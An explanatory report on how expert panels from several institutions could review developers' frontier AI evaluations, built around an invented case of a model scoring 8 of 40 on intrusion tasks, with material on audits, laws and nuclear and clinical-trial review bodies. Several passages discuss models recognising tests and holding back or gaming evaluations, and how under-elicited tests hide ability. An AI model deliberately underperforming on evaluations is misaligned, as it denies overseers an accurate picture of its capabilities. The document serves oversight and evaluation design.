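# How panels from several institutions can deliberate on frontier AI model evaluations

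## What the panels review and who reviews evaluations now

A review panel for frontier AI is a group of experts from several institutions who judge the evidence from tests of an AI model and issue a joint conclusion. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. The developer has usually decided what the results show.

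### From test results to a risk report

In a typical evaluation, testers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The simplest result is a score, such as the share of tasks the model solved. Tests that let the model use tools and work through a long task also produce transcripts, step-by-step records of what it wrote and did. In an expert study, specialists might compare how far volunteers get on a dangerous task with and without the model's help. A developer may also survey its own staff about how much the model speeds up their work. Such a survey covers real work, which a test set rarely does, but it relies on the opinions of the company's own employees.

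The developer uses this material to write its risk report, an argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The argument often depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will take further precautions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then its mitigations, the safeguards against harm. The argument can rest on the capability tests if the model clearly lacks the dangerous ability, but it has to rest on the safeguards if the model has that ability. In both cases, the developer has usually written the threshold, picked the tests and drawn the conclusion, which is a large part of the case for outside review.

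In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised extra precautions once a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It tests models on 40 intrusion tasks, and its internal warning line is 20 solved tasks. The new model solves 8, so the developer concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold. Nine experts from five institutions have 15 working days to judge that claim.

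Eight is well short of 20. But suppose the model had only one attempt at each task, while a real attacker could keep trying. If every task had the same 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The model would then be expected to solve about 27 tasks, which is above the threshold of 20. If the model instead always solves the same 8 tasks and never the other 32, its single-attempt score is also 8 out of 40, but it would still solve only 8 with five attempts.

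Besides changing the number of attempts, testers can give a model more computing time, better tools or extra training. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called "elicitation". A test that under-elicits a model makes it look less capable than it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, requires signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.

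Deception is harder to rule out, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to pass. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for very long-term goals. Mallen also said it is very difficult to know whether results apply much beyond a test's specific settings.

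So the low score in the invented case could mean low ability, poor elicitation or a model holding back. Transcripts may help the nine experts choose. A run that ended when a tool crashed suggests poor elicitation, and a remark by the model about being tested at least raises the possibility that it was holding back. A score can also overstate ability, if the answers were in the model's training data or if the tasks are much tidier than a real network. The score is still useful, but someone has to argue from it to a conclusion, and that argument can be wrong even if the score was calculated correctly.

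### Testing, auditing and judging

Evaluators, auditors and reviewers do different jobs, although people use the terms loosely, as does the September 2026 pledge described below. Evaluators run tests on a model. Auditors check a company's practices and claims against its own policies, the law or a standard. A review panel judges what the evidence supports. In the invented case, an evaluator would run the 40 intrusion tasks. An auditor would check that the developer ran the tests it had promised, on the right version of the model, and that the results reached the people who decide on release. The panel would ask whether a result of 8 out of 40, obtained in that way, is good enough evidence that the model is below the threshold.

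The jobs overlap in practice. Evaluators nearly always interpret their own results, and the fullest proposal for auditing includes considerable judgement. That proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have independent auditors rigorously check whether what developers say about safety and security is true, and measure how they work and what they build against the standards that apply. For this, the auditors would get extensive access to confidential information under secure conditions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the whole company, since a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it.

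Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the findings. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, with more access and less reliance on the company's claims, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A panel that works only from a developer's documents should therefore be modest about what it can certify, even if its members are distinguished.

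Several of their other proposals apply to panels almost unchanged. Auditors should disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. The company should get a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days. They also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors". Many of the contributors work at organisations that already assess AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have relevant experience and also an interest in a larger market for the work.

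### Who did this work in late 2026

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit evaluator that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive or scheme, and SecureBio tests biological capabilities. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group for evaluators. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about how an evaluation was run and conflicts of interest.

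According to one disclosure under that standard, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The invented panel's 15 working days are generous by comparison, but still short if the panel needs a test rerun.

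Independence is also a problem, and disclosure only partly addresses it. METR says it accepts no compensation from AI companies other than access to non-public models and free use of their products, and it concedes that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks overlapping careers are almost unavoidable in a field that needs this much expertise. A panel drawn from several institutions still has this problem, but it can avoid having every member depend on the same developer.

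Developers also hire reviewers directly. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. The arrangement gives reviewers access that outsiders usually lack, but makes them somewhat less independent of the company.

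Governments run their own institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union. In 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), describes as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators. The network therefore offers shared methods rather than joint verdicts on particular models.

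The United States has a more closed process. Under Executive Order 14409, national security agencies are building a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, and participating developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to models that meet the classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. Publication is unlikely to make up for the lack of outside review, as Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release.

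### The September 2026 pledge and the audit laws

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and give the auditors' reports to a board committee. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the accord has no legal weight. Trump still called it "morally binding", and the text allows that later laws might codify it.

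The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their job is also unsettled. The accord called for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, as quoted by NPR, but by December the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) described an auditor who would "monitor model safety". Checking a company's controls and monitoring its models require different skills and access, and a company could reasonably claim to have kept the pledge by hiring an auditor for either.

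In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's new AI law as the only one in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to undergo annual independent audits until 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Civil penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

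The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes having a published framework with thresholds. A developer could pass such an audit while judging poorly whether a given model had crossed a threshold.

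California does not currently require AI developers to undergo audits. Its 2025 transparency law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and empowers government bodies to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

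The European rule concerns testing more than auditing. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories to the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or reasonable efforts fail to secure an evaluator. Signing is optional, and developers can show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission starts enforcement. The EU also has a standing scientific panel of independent experts, but neither the EU code nor the Illinois audit duty requires developers to submit their conclusions about thresholds to a group from several institutions.

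### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

Most outside reviews of frontier models so far have each been done by one organisation. SecureBio reported on its own tests, METR wrote its own reviews, and Anthropic brought in a single consulting firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia where one auditor lacks the necessary expertise, but they give no results from panels that have tried this. There is little direct evidence on how several institutions should deliberate about a frontier model. Much of what a convener can use comes from committees that award research grants, advise on drugs, review nuclear safety or set interest rates, and from experiments on how groups share information.

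Much of that research concerns the choice between synchronous and asynchronous deliberation, which every convener faces early. In synchronous deliberation, members take part at the same time, in a room, by video or by live chat. In asynchronous deliberation, they contribute at different times, usually in writing, such as by commenting on a shared draft over several days. The nine experts with 15 working days could hold two long video meetings, work entirely through written comments, or write first and meet only about the points they still disagree on.

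## Choosing the form of the body and its members

A government, the developer, or researchers acting on their own could convene the nine experts, who would then choose whether to deliberate in writing or in meetings. Who convenes the panel largely determines what evidence it sees and whether anyone has to respond to it.

Existing bodies suggest four forms. A standing statutory panel takes cases as they arise. An event group forms in response to a single discovery or accident. A monitoring committee, like those used in clinical trials, follows confidential results as they come in and can recommend stopping. In joint testing, several government institutes test the same model and compare results.

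| Form | Speed | Access to evidence | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing statutory panel | Slow to set up, faster on repeat cases | May have a legal route to company documents | The law gives its advice a place in the decision | Legal footing, but the government can narrow its remit |
| Event group | Days or weeks | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Mostly the reputation of its members | Varies with who invites and pays the members |
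| Monitoring committee | Fast once it has a charter and a flow of data | Regular access to unpublished results | Recommends, while the sponsor decides | Depends on the charter |
| Joint testing by institutes | Usually months | Its own test results | Each institute answers to its own government | Separate from developers, but not from governments |

An event group is the only one of these forms that a convener could realistically build from nothing to answer a single question with a three-week deadline. It starts with no right to evidence and no assurance that anyone will consider its findings, so the developer would have to grant both in writing beforehand.

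### Standing panels with a legal footing

The EU's scientific panel on AI is probably the closest existing body to a standing review panel for frontier models. The Commission took almost a year to fill it, from opening the call for candidates on 16 June 2025 to announcing the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Sixty is the legal maximum under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works. Members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew.

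The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Its 60 members can't usefully draft one opinion together, so for each task the Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. A rapporteur who needs documents from a developer can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, but only if at least a third of the members (20) agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the request, and the two weeks restart if it asks for more information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents the developer provides.

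The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal test for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model itself or request measures from the developer. It needs a simple majority of all 60 members, so 31 must vote for it however many take part. If the alert rests on a developer's confidential documents, only three members, chosen by the Commission, will have read them. At least 28 of the 31 will be relying on those three colleagues, so for any given case the choice of the three matters more than the choice of the other 57.

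The invented panel could not work at this pace. If the AI Office took two weeks to consider a document request, 10 of the panel's 15 working days would be gone before the developer had sent anything. But a standing panel can at least meet without recruiting anyone first. The European Commission reports that the standing panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss recursive self-improvement, model monitoring, and incidents in which developers lost control of models.

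The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has done comparable work for about seven decades. A company that wants to build a reactor submits a case that the design is safe. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluate that case, and the committee then reviews the main safety issues and advises the commissioners. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes the dispute that led to the committee's legal status. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee reported internally that the application had too little information to show that the reactor could operate safely, but the regulator at the time still issued a conditional construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports public, except for classified material.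 An AI panel that reports only to the developer is in a position like the committee's before 1957, when its reports were internal.

The committee's reviews take more time than the invented panel has. For eight combined licences since 2000, an average of 2.5 months passed between the NRC staff's advanced safety report and the committee's report, out of an average total of 85 months. Repeat work went faster. The committee spent about 53 hours in subcommittee meetings on Hermes, a Kairos Power reactor, and about 19 hours on Hermes 2, which uses the same type of design. The gap between the staff's report and the committee's fell from 3.1 months to 1.4. This is only one pair of cases, but it suggests that a standing AI panel would get quicker at judging successive models from one developer, at least while the developer kept the same tests and threshold.

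Most reviews confirm what the staff already concluded. Across six early site permits, the committee asked for a change only once, when it wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi. The committee has reported that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85% of its 2023 recommendations in full, but that figure is the committee's own, and mild recommendations are easy to accept. The review of NuScale's small reactor design is better evidence of influence. In 2020 the committee found that NuScale could build and operate the design without undue risk, but it listed several issues that might still affect safety. NuScale later returned with a more powerful version, which it had changed to address those issues.

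Bowen and colleagues, who include the former NRC chair Meserve, are sympathetic to the committee but accept that some of its reviews add little, especially reviews of designs the NRC has already approved. They would let the committee decline such cases. A bill described in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (Office of Rep. Harshbarger) would leave that choice to the NRC, and *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA) reports that the bill has passed the House. Who makes this choice matters for an AI panel too, because if a developer or an agency decides which models are novel enough to review, the panel will never see the models that were wrongly left out.

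The NRC has meanwhile issued a rule narrowing the committee's work, following a 2025 executive order to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. The rule was published on 17 November 2026 and takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC will no longer have to refer licence renewals to the committee, and the committee will lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". But limiting a panel to the questions its sponsor thinks to ask may exclude its most useful findings. The rule puts offsite emergency preparedness outside the committee's reviews, although a 1966 committee report on emergency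 planning eventually led to the minimum requirements for emergency plans at US nuclear plants.

### Groups formed around one event

The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a recent example of outside experts assessing an AI developer's unpublished findings under a deadline. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Some of them belonged to the new 21-member group, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group published its initial assessment on 30 November, the day Anthropic released its papers.

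Within those two weeks, the reviewers were able to advise organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes their finding that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" (NIST is the US standards agency). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and considered the key question to be whether improvements could ever reduce the effort needed to break the actual standards.

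Two weeks is close to a best case. The evidence was four mathematics papers, which anyone who doubted the group could read after 30 November. In the invented case, most of the evidence is in transcripts and the model itself, which stay with the developer. Readers would have to take much more of the panel's judgement on trust, and the panel would need time to get access and perhaps to have tests rerun.

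The group's launch was less successful than its assessment. Its website went up before its launch statement and did not explain how the group would select cases and publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, which cites CyberScoop. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported, and people began to guess that Anthropic had broken something important. Weis replied that the group was independent and that the post was not an announcement.

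Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy of the research, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). He had felt obliged to reassure the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe. Much of this was avoidable, because a convener can publish a panel's terms before the panel has a case and agree with the developer on a short statement to release if word gets out. News that outside experts are urgently reviewing an AI model could cause similar alarm.

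The US Cyber Safety Review Board was a hybrid, a standing board that investigated one incident at a time. President Biden created it by executive order, with members from government and industry. Rob Silvers, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, chaired it, and Heather Adkins of Google was vice-chair. Its first report, in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, software used on hundreds of millions of devices. The board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But Silvers conceded that the board had "potentially limited visibility" because operators of critical infrastructure had no duty to report breaches (CBS News, *Panel finds notorious Log4j internet bug did not lead to any "significant" attacks*). Without a right to evidence, the board could not easily tell whether attacks were rare or just underreported.

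In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. The current administration has shrunk the reactor committee but cannot abolish it by memo, because Congress created it by statute.

### Confidential monitoring committees

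Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a form of panel that AI developers have barely used. The committee consists of a handful of clinicians and at least one statistician who have no part in running the trial. They agree a charter with the sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, before they look at any results. The charter sets out when they will meet, what they will see and how large a difference between the treatment groups should make them consider stopping the trial.

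Each meeting usually has two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the investigators discuss recruitment, data quality and other matters that do not reveal which treatment is doing better. They then leave. In the closed session, the committee and an independent statistician look at the results for each treatment group and decide what to recommend. The committee can advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor makes the decision.

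In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of hormone therapy, recommended ending the trial of combined oestrogen and progestin after an average of about five years, instead of the planned eight and a half. The number of breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance, and a summary measure of harms and benefits also suggested net harm. The investigators stopped that part of the study. The limit served part of the purpose of a capability threshold, but the board still had to weigh the other evidence.

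An AI developer could set up a similar committee before it finishes training a model. The charter might give the committee results at fixed points in development, require an extra meeting if the model solves 20 intrusion tasks, and oblige the developer to reply in writing to any recommendation to stop. NRC staff already reply to the reactor committee's recommendations this way, publishing either the changes they will make or their reasons for making none.

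The comparison fails in two ways. First, a trial committee keeps the results by treatment group from the people running the trial so that they can't adjust their behaviour, but an AI developer has usually produced the results itself and already seen them. The closed session would therefore mainly let members speak frankly, though it could also protect test questions that an outside evaluator wants to keep out of training. Second, a trial measures the same outcome throughout, while AI testers may change the tools, the number of attempts and even the tasks between meetings, which makes a limit fixed in advance much less meaningful.

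### Joint testing by government institutes

A panel usually judges evidence that somebody else produced, but government institutes can run the tests themselves. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a first joint testing exercise in November 2024, on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. By July 2025 their international network had completed a third, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

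The participants used common tasks so that they could compare results across institutes and languages. They also checked the verdicts of AI judges, models that grade another model's work, against human verdicts. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents consistently, not to rate the models. It was sensible to start there, because institutes that run different tests can learn little about a model from a disagreement between their results. Because of this focus on methods, the exercises don't show how the institutes would settle a dispute over whether a model had crossed a threshold.

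The invented panel could still use the method on a small scale by asking two institutes to run each of the developer's 40 tasks five times, or 200 runs per institute, with the same tools and time limits. If both found that the model solved about 27 tasks, the panel would have good reason to doubt the developer's conclusion. If one found 8 and the other 27, the panel would first have to find out what they had done differently. To finish within 15 working days, the institutes would need access to the model almost immediately.

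### Individuals or delegates, and how many

A convener has to decide whether members speak for themselves or for their institutions. Members of the EU panel and the cryptography group serve in a personal capacity, so their conclusions do not bind their employers. This makes it easier for them to change position or to say something awkward about a company their employer deals with. Members who represent their institutions can offer the computers, staff and official backing that joint testing needs. But they may have to check with their superiors before agreeing to anything, which could easily take several of the 15 days.

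Governments may still choose the members of a panel who serve as individuals. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, but the Secretary-General proposed them and governments appointed them by a vote of the General Assembly in February 2026. It is reasonable to worry that governments will prefer experts who suit them, and the panel's founding rules partly address this. The UN held an open call for candidates, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States still voted against the appointments, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel summarises research on AI rather than judging particular models, so it has less reason to clash with any one developer than a review panel would.

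In the invented case, it is better for members to serve in a personal capacity. Each of the five institutions should agree in a short signed letter to release its people for 15 days and not to instruct them. An institution that also wants to run tests can do so under its own name, as a supplier to the panel.

The reactor committee has worked with nine members over the past year. The law allows at most 15, and the new NRC rule requires at least seven. In a two-hour meeting, nine people could each speak for about 13 minutes, 21 people for less than six, and 60 people for two. The EU panel avoids this problem by giving each task to three people.

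Adding members also improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each member estimates the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, every estimate has the same typical error, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, nine members are about as accurate as 2.6 independent members, and 60 are only as accurate as 3.2. If the convener picks nine people with different training and employers, and ρ falls to 0.1, those nine are as accurate as five independent members. These values of ρ are invented, but they illustrate how nine varied members can be more accurate than 60 similar ones. Averaging does not remove an error that all the members share, such as trusting a test that the model has learned to recognise.

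### Finding the missing expertise

It is safer for conveners to start with the weak points in the developer's argument and find someone who could test each of them than to start with well-known names, as they tend to do. The NRC takes the safer approach when it fills a vacancy. In the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates* (2026), it advertised one seat on the reactor committee and asked for experience with reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, because companies are now proposing such designs.

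The cryptography group was strong on its main subject. IT之家's *松口气* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, lists eight of the 21 members as experts in lattice cryptography or lattice algorithms. It lists none as a specialist in quantum algorithms, although the most important claim was about a quantum algorithm. Some members may well know the subject, since such lists are brief, but a convener should look for this kind of gap before the evidence arrives.

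Outside experts can fill gaps in a panel's expertise without becoming members. When the reactor committee reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 design, it heard concerns from an academic at Duke University, examined one of the technical points and concluded that Westinghouse's figures were conservative enough. On the EU panel, three members can ask for a public hearing with outside parties. A 15-day review is too short for a hearing but leaves time for an afternoon's call with a specialist.

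### Interests and money

The EU's conflict rule is strict about current ties. During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, which also covers close family. But the implementing regulation sets no cooling-off period for people who used to work at a provider, though Brundage and colleagues want one for auditors. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is a member, as is Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The rule covers members' own contracts more clearly than their employers' contracts. It is a sensible compromise, because a panel that excluded everyone with past or indirect ties would lose many of the people who know how these tests work. But it makes it important that someone reads the declarations.

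The NRC focuses more on financial interests. A candidate for the reactor committee may have interests in the nuclear industry, but might have to sell shares or give up contracts and grants before appointment. The NRC also considers how many cases a candidate would have to sit out. If a panel has only one case, anyone who would have to sit out part of it should be a witness instead.

Two members of the cryptography group have ties to the cryptocurrency industry, according to The Block. Justin Thaler is a research partner at the investment firm a16z, and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain company. Markets were reacting to rumours about encryption at the time, so members with early knowledge could in principle have traded on it, though there is no sign that anyone did. A panel on an AI company that is listed or about to list its shares should bar members from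 trading in the company and its close competitors until the result is public.

Payment can also influence a panel. The EU pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no such pay for the panel's most independent work, the alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Weis said in Business Today's *Could new AI breakthroughs weaken Internet's encryption?* that the cryptographers were volunteers. Volunteering keeps developers' money out, but it favours people whose employers will give them the time, and a group that relies on goodwill may struggle to handle five cases in a year.

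The reactor committee's spending gives some idea of what a panel might cost. The committee charges its work to the NRC's budget rather than to the company under review. Bowen and colleagues divide its yearly spending by the number of reports it produces and estimate an average cost of $183,000 to $245,000 per report, excluding the time that companies and NRC staff spend answering questions. In fiscal year 2023, the committee had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff. Staff pay made up 73% of the budget and members' pay 15%.

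Members earned about $70,000 each that year, or $700 a day if they worked the roughly 100 days that the NRC asks for. At that rate, nine AI experts would cost about $95,000 for 15 days. Private consultants would probably charge more. Nine experts with full-time jobs elsewhere will not chase missing transcripts or keep track of draft versions, so the invented panel should have at least two full-time staff. The developer can contribute to the cost if it pays the convener in full before the work starts. The members should know that their fees don't depend on their conclusions.

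### The nine members of the example panel

The convener chooses members who together cover the main doubts about the score of 8 out of 40, and takes no more than two from any one institution.

| Member | Institution | Main question for this member |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, an experienced reviewer of technical evidence | University | Has the panel answered the question it was given? |
| Statistician | University | What does 8 out of 40 imply about repeated attempts? |
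| Elicitation specialist | Government institute | Would better tools or more computing time raise the score? |
| Threat analyst | Government institute | How much time and money would a real attacker have? |
| Test engineer | Independent evaluator | Did the test environment work, and had the model seen the tasks before? |
| Transcript analyst | Independent evaluator | Did the model recognise the test or hold back? |
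| Intrusion specialist | Security company | How do the 40 tasks compare with a real break-in? |
| Network defender | Security company | What counts as a "well-defended" network? |
| Safety-case specialist | Nuclear safety consultancy | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? |

If a conflict of interest removes both members from one institution, seven remain. But losing the independent evaluator would leave nobody whose main job is to read transcripts, so the convener should have a replacement ready for that seat in particular.

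On the first day, the convener finds that the evaluator gets free access to the developer's models for its other research, as METR does from several companies. Neither of the evaluator's two panel members worked on the tests under review, so the convener keeps them, but publishes the connection and asks someone else to write the first draft on the transcripts. The panel also has nobody who has recently trained a frontier model, because most people with that experience work for a developer. One of the developer's engineers will answer questions as a witness, and a former engineer from a rival company, who left two years ago and holds no shares in either firm, will advise the panel on whether the answers are plausible.

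## Setting the question and sharing the evidence

The example panel only has to judge the developer's claim that the threshold was "not crossed". It doesn't have to decide whether the developer should release the model or whether the threshold is in the right place. "Is this model safe?" would be too broad a question for its nine members to answer in 15 working days. A member who worries about fraud and another who worries about attacks on power stations could answer it differently even if they agreed on all the evidence.

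Splitting a question also keeps one finding from obscuring another. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A single verdict would have either left out the second finding ("safe") or contradicted the first ("unsafe").

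Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A panel will therefore often have to write the claims itself, using the developer's risk report. It should then ask the developer to confirm in writing that these claims fairly represent its argument. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the result can say that the panel judged an argument the developer never made.

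### Agreeing what the threshold means

The developer's threshold, a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, is ambiguous in several ways. "Can" might mean once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. "Well-defended" might describe a firm that installs its software updates, or one with staff watching the network all night. "Without human help" may or may not allow a person to choose the target and rent the servers.

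On the first morning, the threat analyst and the network defender propose a reading of the threshold. The model has crossed it if it would take over an administrator's account in at least one attempt in ten at a company with up-to-date software and round-the-clock monitoring. For each attempt, a person supplies only the company's name and $10,000 of computing time. These numbers are invented, and another panel could defend different ones. Fixing the numbers before seeing any new results matters more than which numbers the panel picks, because afterwards panelists may be tempted to choose the reading that fits the answer they already prefer. If the developer objects, the panel can judge the claim under both its own reading and the developer's, and report whether the answer changes.

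### The claims behind "not crossed"

The panel then breaks the developer's argument into five claims.

| Claim | Evidence the panel needs | Members who lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model able to break into such a network would solve at least 20 of the 40 tasks | Task descriptions, human experts' times on the tasks, records of real break-ins | Intrusion specialist, network defender |
| 2. The developer ran the tests properly on the right version of the model | Version records, settings, crash logs, a search of the training data for the tasks | Test engineer |
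| 3. With a real attacker's attempts, tools and computing time, the model would still solve fewer than 20 | Repeat runs, results with better tools | Elicitation specialist, statistician, threat analyst |
| 4. The model was not holding back | Full transcripts, runs after extra training on similar tasks | Transcript analyst |
| 5. Nothing outside the tests points the other way | Incident reports, records of staff use, other evaluators' findings | Safety-case specialist |

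Evidence could show any of these claims to be false, which is the main test of a useful claim. It helps if the leading members write down in advance what would make them reject their claim. For claim 3, that could be a rerun in which the model solves 20 or more tasks within five attempts.

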